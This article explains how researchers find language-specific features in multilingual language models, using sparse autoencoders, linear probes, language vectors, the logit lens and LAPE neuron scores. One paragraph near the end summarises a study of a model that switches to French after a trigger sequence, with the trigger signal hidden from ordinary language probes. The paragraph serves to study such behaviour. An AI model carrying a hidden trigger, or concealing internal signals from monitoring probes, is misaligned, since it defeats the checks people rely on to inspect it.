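# Identifying language-specific features in fine-tuned multilingual language models

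## What language-specific features are and where they are sought

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of weights. No part of it is designed for a particular language, but some of its internal signals are active mainly on text in one language. Researchers call such a signal a language-specific feature if its score on a stated measure passes a stated threshold. For example, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has a high average activation on Chinese sentences and a very low one on their translations into other languages.

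Language-specific features are of practical interest because some models serve some users worse than others. A chat model may answer well in English, less well in Thai, and now and then in a language the user did not ask for, a fault known as language confusion. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* reports a test of 30 open-ended Thai prompts on Tiny Aya Global, an instruction-tuned model that covers about 70 languages. The model answered in Thai 29 times, but when prompted about Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, it produced a biography of an Indian television actress born in Kolkata, in perfectly grammatical Thai. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by their strength on that answer, found a very active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the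 Chinese disappeared.

The Qwen3 model answered in the wrong language, while Tiny Aya used the right language but got the facts wrong. It is easy to see how a language feature could help with Qwen3's error, but much less obvious whether such features are related to the quality of the Thai answers.

### From neurons to features

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. One layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the total, so an error in that contribution does little harm, but a large error in the stream itself badly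 damages the model's predictions.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The block expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. The model in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and 36 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or nearly 400,000 neurons in total.

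Neurons are the obvious first place to look for language signals because studying them requires no extra training, and anyone with the weights can record how often each one is active on each language. LAPE, a widely used score that is low when a unit is active mostly on one language, began as a neuron score. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active on both Thai text and chemical formulas, its activity is poor evidence of Thai, and switching it off harms the model's performance on chemical formulas as well.

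Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron can be active for many features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the hypothesis that a representation is a combination of separate, interpretable features, each of which is a direction in the activation space. The length along that direction gives the feature's strength. Only a few features are active at any moment, and there are more features than dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, whose small overlaps rarely interfere when few features are active together. A neuron that lies partly along many of these directions will be active for all of them.

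If that picture is right, directions are a better target than neurons, which is why Deng and colleagues moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders. The picture remains a hypothesis, and the Llama Scope paper cites counterexamples. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, likewise calls it a "motivating hypothesis" that features are closer to having one meaning each. Researchers can check this by inspecting the inputs that activate a feature most. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) run their tests on both neurons and features, which seems safer.

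### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately on activations from a finished model. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

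The first equation is the encoder. It produces $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and each number is the activation of one feature. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction for feature $i$. The encoder shows which texts activate a feature, and the decoder gives the direction to add or remove to change the model's behaviour. The training signal is the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, which uses no language labels, so researchers find any language features in the dictionary after training.

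Without a further constraint the autoencoder could rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ by using a little of everything. Three ways of preventing this are in common use.

The oldest combines the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with an L1 penalty. Training then minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. The penalty discourages weak, unnecessary activations, but it also pulls down the strong ones that ought to be strong.

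TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations at each token. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty, $\lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$, is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, regardless of their size. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate one. Both methods do more than L1 to separate choosing which features are active from estimating how active they are.

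TopK and JumpReLU can keep different numbers of features. Suppose four features have values of 5, 3, 0.4 and −1 before either rule is applied. TopK with $K=2$ keeps the 5 and the 3, and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 1. If the values at the next token are 5, 4, 3.9 and −1, JumpReLU keeps three features, while TopK still keeps two and discards the 3.9. TopK can therefore set a language feature to zero merely because other features at that token are stronger. In the Llama Scope suite, He and colleagues avoid this by training with TopK and then replacing it with a threshold that leaves $K$ features active on average.

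Whether a feature counts as active depends on the autoencoder's settings. The Tiny Aya autoencoders had a training budget of 64 features per token, but about 140 are active with the thresholds that Cohere Labs uses after training. These looser thresholds put some weak features into the group that is active on many languages.

A feature in a small dictionary may also break into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also discusses feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a broader one's activity. A general Spanish feature might then fail to activate on Spanish words that have their own features. Any count of a model's Spanish features therefore depends on the autoencoder used.

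### Language, script, tokens or topic

A unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) that is active only on the Thai text in a test set may be responding to the Thai script, a handful of frequent tokens, or a common subject in Thai texts, such as Thai place names, rather than to the language as a whole. Cohere Labs' hand-checked features from Tiny Aya include a detector for Thai script that is active on nearly all Thai text. Another feature responds to the Javanese relative pronoun *sing*, and a third to German pronouns and particles such as *sie* and *zu*. The last two count as language-specific when measured by their activations, but each responds to only a small part of its language.

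Script is the hardest of these to separate from language, because many languages share their script with few or no others. To separate the two, Verma and colleagues automatically transliterated sentences from non-Latin scripts into Latin letters and selected the language-associated units for each version independently. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between native and romanised text was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE features, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Hindi with and without diacritics also had largely separate sets. The separation persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which understand romanised text better.

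This is strong evidence that many so-called language units are bound to script. I would not stretch it to all of them.

Automatic transliteration produces different spellings from the ones people use when they type Hindi in Latin letters, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar strings.

The role of tokens is easier to test. Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the vocabulary and script but destroys the syntax, and then selected the language-specific units again. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the new and original sets often exceeded 0.7. Several Latin-script languages lost more of their SAE features, but not more of their neurons. Word order evidently contributes little to which units are selected.

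The features respond to a word's context as well as to the word itself. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish beginning than on its own, and activated its own language's feature less. The Korean result is stronger evidence that context matters, because Korean nouns share neither script nor spelling with Spanish. The two experiments are compatible because shuffling a Spanish sentence leaves every word surrounded by Spanish, whereas adding a Spanish prefix changes a foreign word's surroundings.

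Researchers can come closer to removing topic than any other confound by using a parallel corpus, which has the same content in several languages. The standard one is FLORES-200, which contains translations of English sentences into 200 languages. If a feature is active on the Thai version of a sentence but inactive on the other versions, the sentence's topic cannot be the reason. Deng and colleagues use a ten-language subset, Verma and colleagues use an extension called FLORES+, and Cohere Labs uses about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages.

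Script and vocabulary still differ between languages in parallel text. Cohere Labs points out that FLORES-200 also contains the same names and Latin-script technical terms in every language. Translation also leaves traces in style (translationese). Salamanca and colleagues describe this in translated training prompts, which also keep an English-centred framing and neglect local culture. Test sentences translated from English may have the same problems, so a test that uses them could easily miss a feature for how Thai speakers write about their own affairs.

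Sentences with the same meaning can activate very different numbers of features in different languages. On the same FLORES-200 sentences, Cohere Labs found about 645 active features per token for Irish in Tiny Aya Global, against 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Counting per character instead moves Gujarati from last place towards the middle. A score that ignores differences in how languages are split into tokens will therefore favour some languages, regardless of how language-specific their features are.

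### Base and tuned checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training the base model further on requests and good answers, and a language-adapted model by training it further on particular languages. Either kind of training can change how strongly a feature is active or what it does, so a result from a base model may not hold for the chat model that people use.

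Tiny Aya is an example of how these kinds mix. Salamanca and colleagues first trained Tiny Aya Base on 6 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on data from all regions to make Tiny Aya Global, and separately on regional mixtures of languages. They merged each regional model's weights with Global's to produce Earth (for Africa and West Asia), Fire (South Asia) and Water (Asia-Pacific and Europe). Cohere's *Tiny Aya* documentation lists Global and the three regional models as instruction-tuned, so the regional models are both instruction-tuned and language-adapted. English remained the best-represented language in every mixture. Even the base model saw instruction-style data in all the languages during the last phase of its pretraining.

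### The public suites

Training autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Most researchers therefore use suites of autoencoders released by others, and the choice of suite determines which model checkpoint and text the autoencoders were trained on.

| Suite | Described by | Checkpoints | Text for training the autoencoders | Sparsity |
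|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B base, all layers; 27B base, three layers; 9B instruction-tuned, three layers | Gemma 1 pretraining mix, mainly English | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, each base and instruction-tuned | Gemma 3 pretraining mix; chats for the tuned models | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B base, all layers | SlimPajama | TopK, then JumpReLU |
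| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models; Qwen3.5-27B instruction-tuned | In-house pretraining data | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | FineWeb-Edu | JumpReLU |
| Tiny Aya SAEs | Cohere Labs | Tiny Aya Global, Earth, Fire and Water, layer 28 only | CulturaX, balanced over 61 languages | TopK variant, then JumpReLU |

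An autoencoder for a tuned model may not have been trained on any chats. For the tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues used ordinary pretraining documents with chat markers added around them. Alibaba Cloud states that it trained the Qwen-Scope autoencoders, which cover one tuned model, on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' pretraining data. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) continued training the base models' autoencoders on real user prompts with answers from the tuned Gemma 3 models. This gives matched base and tuned autoencoders at five model sizes, the best public material for a before-and-after comparison. Qwen3-8B also has autoencoders for both versions, but they come from different suites, with different training texts and sparsity rules, and in June 2026 the weights for the tuned version's autoencoder had been promised but not released.

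Researchers can also apply a base model's autoencoder to the fine-tuned version of that model. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on answers from the tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that the base autoencoders damaged the model's predictions only slightly more than autoencoders made for the tuned model, although they reconstructed the activations less faithfully. This result is an average over a general sample of chat prompts, so it doesn't show how well the transfer works for Thai.

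The language of an autoencoder's training text may matter more than the checkpoint. Training an autoencoder reduces its average error, so its dictionary mostly represents directions that occur often, with little space for a direction that matters only for a rare language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) gives this reason for training on multilingual text and argues that English-only autoencoders represent rarer language-specific features weakly or lose them altogether. The Gemma Scope results are consistent with this. Of the kinds of text that Lieberum and colleagues tested, the autoencoders did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and the researchers suspect that the mainly English training text is the reason. The Tiny Aya suite avoids most of this problem, but its training text lacked six African languages, including Hausa and Zulu. Failing to find a Hausa feature in that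 suite, or a Thai feature in a mainly English dictionary, is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

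## Reading the language from hidden states

The simplest way to look for language signals is to record a model's activations without changing them. Researchers run text in known languages through the model, save the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors after each layer) and test what they can learn about the language from those vectors. Their usual tools are linear probes, language vectors and the logit lens.

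### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, here its language, from a hidden state. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed. Each sentence produces one vector per token at every layer, and the researcher reduces these to a single vector $\mathbf{h}$, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. The probe computes a score for each language and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

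$$P(\ell \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_\ell\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_k}}.$$

The researcher fits the parameters $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on most of the sentences to give the correct languages high probability, then measures accuracy on the held-out sentences and repeats the procedure at the next layer. Each score is a weighted sum of coordinates, so high accuracy means flat boundaries are enough to separate the languages.

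Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed six models, including the fine-tuned OpenMath2-8B, OpenR1-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, on English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. After the first layer, accuracy averaged over the five languages was at least 92.8% in every model. The averages over all layers ranged from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which does not match the 99.8% average in the paper's introduction. OpenMath2-8B, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 95.5%, so the language was about as easy to identify after fine-tuning as before. Accuracy was lowest for Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, where a linear probe averaged 71.6% and a small neural network 80.1%, so the linear probe missed some of the information.

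Martins and Dunn (2026) ran a harder test in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, using 200 language varieties with 5,000 sentences each. They probed the base model Llama-3.2-1B and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The average F1 was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Earlier studies had found language-specific information mostly in the first and last layers, and some described the middle layers as language-neutral. Martins and Dunn found almost as much of it in the middle layers as at either end.

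The depth at which language seems to appear depends partly on which tokens the researcher reads. Kim and Lee kept only the final token, and at layer 0, before any attention, their probes did about as well as guessing, probably because the final token is often a full stop or a marker that several languages share. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) used one random token per sentence and found that language identification in models of this type, including the base model BLOOM-7B1, started weak and improved with depth. Martins and Dunn averaged over all tokens and got their best results at the first layer.

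### Language vectors

A language vector is the mean activation on one language minus the mean activation on the others. It reflects only averages, whereas a probe can use any difference that helps it classify.

The idea comes from work on XLM-R, a model that predicts masked words in 100 languages. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) took about 262,000 token vectors in each of 88 languages. For each language, they found the mean and the directions in which its vectors varied most. Half of the languages needed no more than 335 of the model's 768 dimensions. They then projected one language's vectors onto the directions of another. This made the model's predictions much worse, but did much less harm in the middle layers when they kept the original language's mean. In those layers, the vectors of different languages therefore vary in similar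 directions and differ mainly in their means.

Chang and colleagues also shifted the vectors from one language's mean to another's and projected them onto the target language's subspace, centered on its mean. This raised the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary from 10% to 47%. The axes that best separated the languages grouped them loosely by family in the middle layers, and more closely by script in the early layers and the last one. Other axes encoded a token's position or part of speech and were much the same for every language.

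Researchers can also find a language direction without labels. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) pools token vectors from parallel translations and takes the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. This works if language is the largest source of variation. Using parallel text makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

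With many languages, the relations between the vectors become interesting in themselves. *Multilingual Steering by Design* computes one vector for each of 21 FLORES-200 languages in the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between every pair of vectors, which gives a matrix $C$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and defines two scores for each layer:

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1 - f.$$

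The first, multilinguality, is the share of variance in the first principal component of the correlations. The second is separability. The paper interprets $f$ as the degree to which languages share a common direction, but the definition of the vectors in its appendix makes this misleading. With $N$ languages, equal numbers of tokens, language means $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$ and an overall mean $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$,

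$$\mathbf{v}_i = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\boldsymbol{\mu}_j = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\boldsymbol{\mu}_i-\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\right), \qquad \sum_i \mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{0}.$$

Subtracting $\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ removes anything that all the languages share. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so they cannot all point in the same direction.

The same fact means that the first component puts some languages at one end of its axis and some at the other. Let $r_i$ be the length of $\mathbf{v}_i$ after subtracting the average of its coordinates, as Pearson correlation does. Because the vectors sum to zero, $C\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{0}$. $C$ is symmetric, so its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Every entry of $\mathbf{r}$ is positive, so that eigenvector must have entries of both signs. This still holds when languages have unequal numbers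 of tokens, because the weights in the sum change but stay positive.

A high $f$ therefore means that a single contrast between groups of languages dominates. Suppose four languages have means at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along one line. Every correlation is then 1 or −1, so $f=1$ and separability is zero, yet a probe could still tell the four languages apart. If 21 languages were instead all equally far from one another, each pair would have a correlation of −0.05, and $f$ would be 0.05. The dominant contrast might be between scripts, or between languages with much and little training data, but $f$ does not identify it, nor does it measure shared meaning.

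The scores still help describe the layers. In the residual stream, the two scores are equal at about layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 14 and 23 of Gemma-2-9B, and the paper uses these crossing points to choose where to steer. At layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B, the vectors for Romance languages resemble one another, as do those for Germanic languages. Shared vocabulary might explain this division, but script cannot, because all of these languages use the Latin alphabet. The Llama Scope autoencoders have lower separability than the residual stream at every layer, which suggests that they lose some distinctions between languages.

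### The logit lens

At its last step, a model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax to get next-token probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that step early, to the state at layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{p}^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}^{(l)})\right).$$

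The result is a ranking of tokens that the model might output if it stopped there.

The best-known use of the lens on language is *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested pretrained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. The researchers chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could read both probabilities directly. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word ("flower") rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word became clearly dominant only in the last five layers. The pattern was the same when the model had to fill in a missing Chinese word, but when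 it only had to repeat one, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English and back. The lens can only produce tokens from the vocabulary, so even a state that represented a flower in no particular language would come out as a word in some language. That word would probably be English, because English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%.

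Assigning tokens to languages requires further choices, because a token such as "an" is common in English, French and German. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, while *LinguaMap* (2026) joins the decoded tokens into whole words and runs a language identifier on them. *Language Defaults Before Content* measures scripts and English function words separately, which shows more of how the output language develops across layers. When the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of Latin-script tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19. English function words peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and had almost disappeared by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Activation patching, which copies activations from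 one run into another, mostly gave the same starting layers.

The intermediate stage can also be in Latin script without being English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to transliterate Malayalam words into other scripts. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of the word's romanised form, *kaduva*, appeared between layers 20 and 40, before the Devanagari. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts. Counting Latin-script tokens as English would therefore overestimate how much English is involved.

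The language of the middle layers varies among tuned reasoning models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking on science, mathematics and coding problems. Qwen-3 moved towards English earlier than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. The paper calls this evidence "suggestive rather than causal".

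The most serious challenge to such results comes from *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), which applied several methods to the same hidden states in up to 12 models. One was the raw logit lens, and another was the tuned lens, which first passes each state through a learned map that predicts the final hidden state. The third fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer and calculated which distribution a new state most probably came from.

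On open-ended questions in languages other than English, the raw lens gave English far more probability than the Gaussian method did. The gap was especially large for Llama-3.1, where the Gaussian method already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured that language, but its training pushes it towards the final output, so it might hide any English stage. Wendler and colleagues had refused to use it because of this training.

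Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to increase the English signal, since instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. They found only modest differences between base and instruction-tuned versions, much smaller than the changes during pretraining. None of the methods can be checked against a known correct answer, so anyone who claims that a model "thinks in English" needs to name the method they used. The raw lens is the method most likely to support that claim.

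### What high probe accuracy shows

A probe can identify the language with very little processing by the model, because the tokens already reveal it. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) probed the text encoders of two image-and-text models on 13 languages. In MetaCLIP-2, accuracy was between 96% and 99% from layer 0 onwards. In SigLIP-2, it was between 71% and 83%, far above the 7.7% expected from guessing. Since Martins and Dunn's probes also did best at the first layer, their result could come largely from information about token identity that persists to the end of the network.

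The standard check on a probe is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels the corpus and trains the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe reaches 95% on real tags and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is 5 points, and it may have learned little more than which tag goes with each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the representation may still contain the property being probed.

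Control tasks are less informative about language than about parts of speech. The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb, but a word in Thai script is almost always Thai, so a list of words and their labels works well for identifying the language. If a researcher instead gave random labels to whole sentences, the control probe would do no better than chance on new sentences, and the real probe would look highly selective even if it relied only on token identity.

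A better comparison is with a classifier that has only the surface features. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) makes this comparison for a different property, whether Llama-3.1-8B follows the user or the system prompt when they conflict. A classifier given only a description of each prompt reached 0.80 balanced accuracy and the activation probe reached 0.97, so the relevant gain was 17 points, much less than the probe's lead over chance. For language, the equivalent classifier would use only token counts. Kim and Lee, and Martins and Dunn, mainly compare layers with one another.

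Kim and Lee argue that their probes rely on more than surface features. They assigned each token in the vocabulary to the language whose probe direction it most resembled, then checked what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. The share was around 1% for Spanish, French and German. But they identified tokens in these languages by their accented letters, which most Spanish words lack, so a low share was almost inevitable. For Chinese, the share was 16.4% in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.9% in English-centred ones. They attribute the difference to training data, although a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens could also produce it.

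Martins and Dunn's probe was almost perfect on Thai, the only language in their data written in Thai script, but had an F1 of only about 0.76 on Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues used transliterated text to separate script from language. They kept the language constant and trained probes to distinguish native-script from romanised versions of the same Hindi and Arabic sentences. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones.

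The low starting point is odd because Devanagari and Latin text have different tokens from the start. It may be an effect of scale, since Martins and Dunn standardised the vectors at each layer before fitting their probe, and a probe can miss a real difference if the values are very small. These probes detect script within a language. Training a probe on Hindi in Devanagari and testing it on romanised Hindi would better show whether the model represents Hindi independently of its script.

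Closely related languages that share a script are a stricter test. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 parallel sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of Llama-3.2-1B, 98–99% of the sentences had hidden states closest to their own language's average, although the content was the same in all three. Because Spanish and Portuguese differ in many common words, the researchers also collected 70 strings that are valid in both, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week").

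They placed a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each string and recorded only the vectors of the string itself. The vectors moved towards the language of the added sentence. The string's tokens were the same each time, so they cannot explain the movement. This is much better evidence of a language signal than high accuracy on ordinary text. Deng and colleagues also found that Spanish text before a foreign noun strengthens a Spanish feature on that noun.

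The same strings support the weaker claim that the model treats ambiguous text as Spanish. At layer 8, 77% of them were closest to the Portuguese average. At layer 16, none were closest to Portuguese and 68% were closest to French, as were 97% of the clearly Portuguese strings. A more likely explanation is that averages from parliamentary speeches are a poor reference for short news sentences at that layer.

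Code-switching, the mixing of languages in one text, can show whether hidden states reflect a text's grammar as well as its words. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied ten models, including the instruction-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For example, "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" has English grammar and a Korean book title, and "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" is the reverse. They calculated the cosine similarity of each mixed question to its all-English version and subtracted its similarity to the version in the other language. After a correction for the similarity of unrelated questions, the average difference in the upper layers was +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for those with the other language's grammar.

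Questions with English grammar also contained more English tokens, 59% against 40%. The difference remained when Park and colleagues kept only questions with a balanced mix of tokens from the two languages. But when they used the same words in a different order, the language of the words determined which side a question fell on, and the grammar changed only how far it fell to that side. This fits Verma and colleagues' finding that shuffling words has little effect on which units count as language-specific.

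### Why readable information may go unused

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own probes and treats whether the model uses a direction as a separate question.

The structure of the residual stream explains how unused information can survive. Every layer adds to the stream, so the original token embeddings, which reveal the language, remain part of the sum unless a later layer cancels them. A later component responds to the stream only through its own weights. Suppose it computes $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ and the probe's direction $\mathbf{w}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Moving the state any distance $a$ along $\mathbf{w}$ then has no effect on that component, because

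$$\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+a\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h}.$$

The probe could be right every time while the component's output did not depend on that direction at all.

Verma and colleagues found a similar gap between what probes can recover and what affects generation. Probes recovered typological properties of languages, such as their syntax and family, more easily from deeper layers. But when the researchers intervened on the units, generation depended most on those that stayed the same when the surface form of the text changed. A unit's alignment with typology predicted its importance less well.

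A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches to French after a trigger sequence. Probes for French and English classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. On triggered text, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, even though the hidden states in those layers carried the signal that produced the French output. The paper's explanation is that the trigger signal lies in directions perpendicular to the one for ordinary French. A test of this was inconclusive because the direction for ordinary French was poorly defined in the layers where the signal was hardest to detect.

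## Neurons that respond to one language

Researchers usually identify language-specific neurons in two stages. They first select the neurons whose activity differs most between languages. The model may not use those differences, so they then mask the neurons, overwriting their values during a forward pass, and measure how much worse the model becomes at each language. If masking the "German" neurons makes the model worse at German but not at French, the model probably uses them for German.

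### How LAPE scores a neuron

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score behind most of this work, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They run text in each language through the model and count how often each neuron is active, meaning that its value is above zero after the nonlinear function. For neuron $j$ with value $a_j$, the activation probability in language $k$ is

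$$p_j^k = P(a_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k).$$

They then divide each probability by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

$$\tilde p_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \ln \tilde p_j^k.$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 36% of German tokens, 2% of Dutch tokens and 1% each of French and Thai tokens. Dividing these rates by their sum gives 0.9, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025, which have an entropy of about 0.43. A neuron equally active on all four languages has the highest possible entropy, $\ln 4$ or about 1.39. One equally active on two languages and inactive on the others has an entropy of about 0.69.

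Dividing all four probabilities by 100 leaves the score at 0.43, because the normalisation cancels the factor. The neuron would then be active on only 0.36% of German tokens, perhaps on a single common word, so LAPE also needs a minimum-activity filter. Tang and colleagues kept neurons that were in the lowest 1% by entropy and whose activation probability passed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The original German neuron, at 0.36, would not pass this filter.

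Other researchers have varied these settings. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects between 1% and 5% of neurons and uses the 95th percentile both to discard neurons with weak activity and to decide which languages a neuron belongs to. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, calls the method "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

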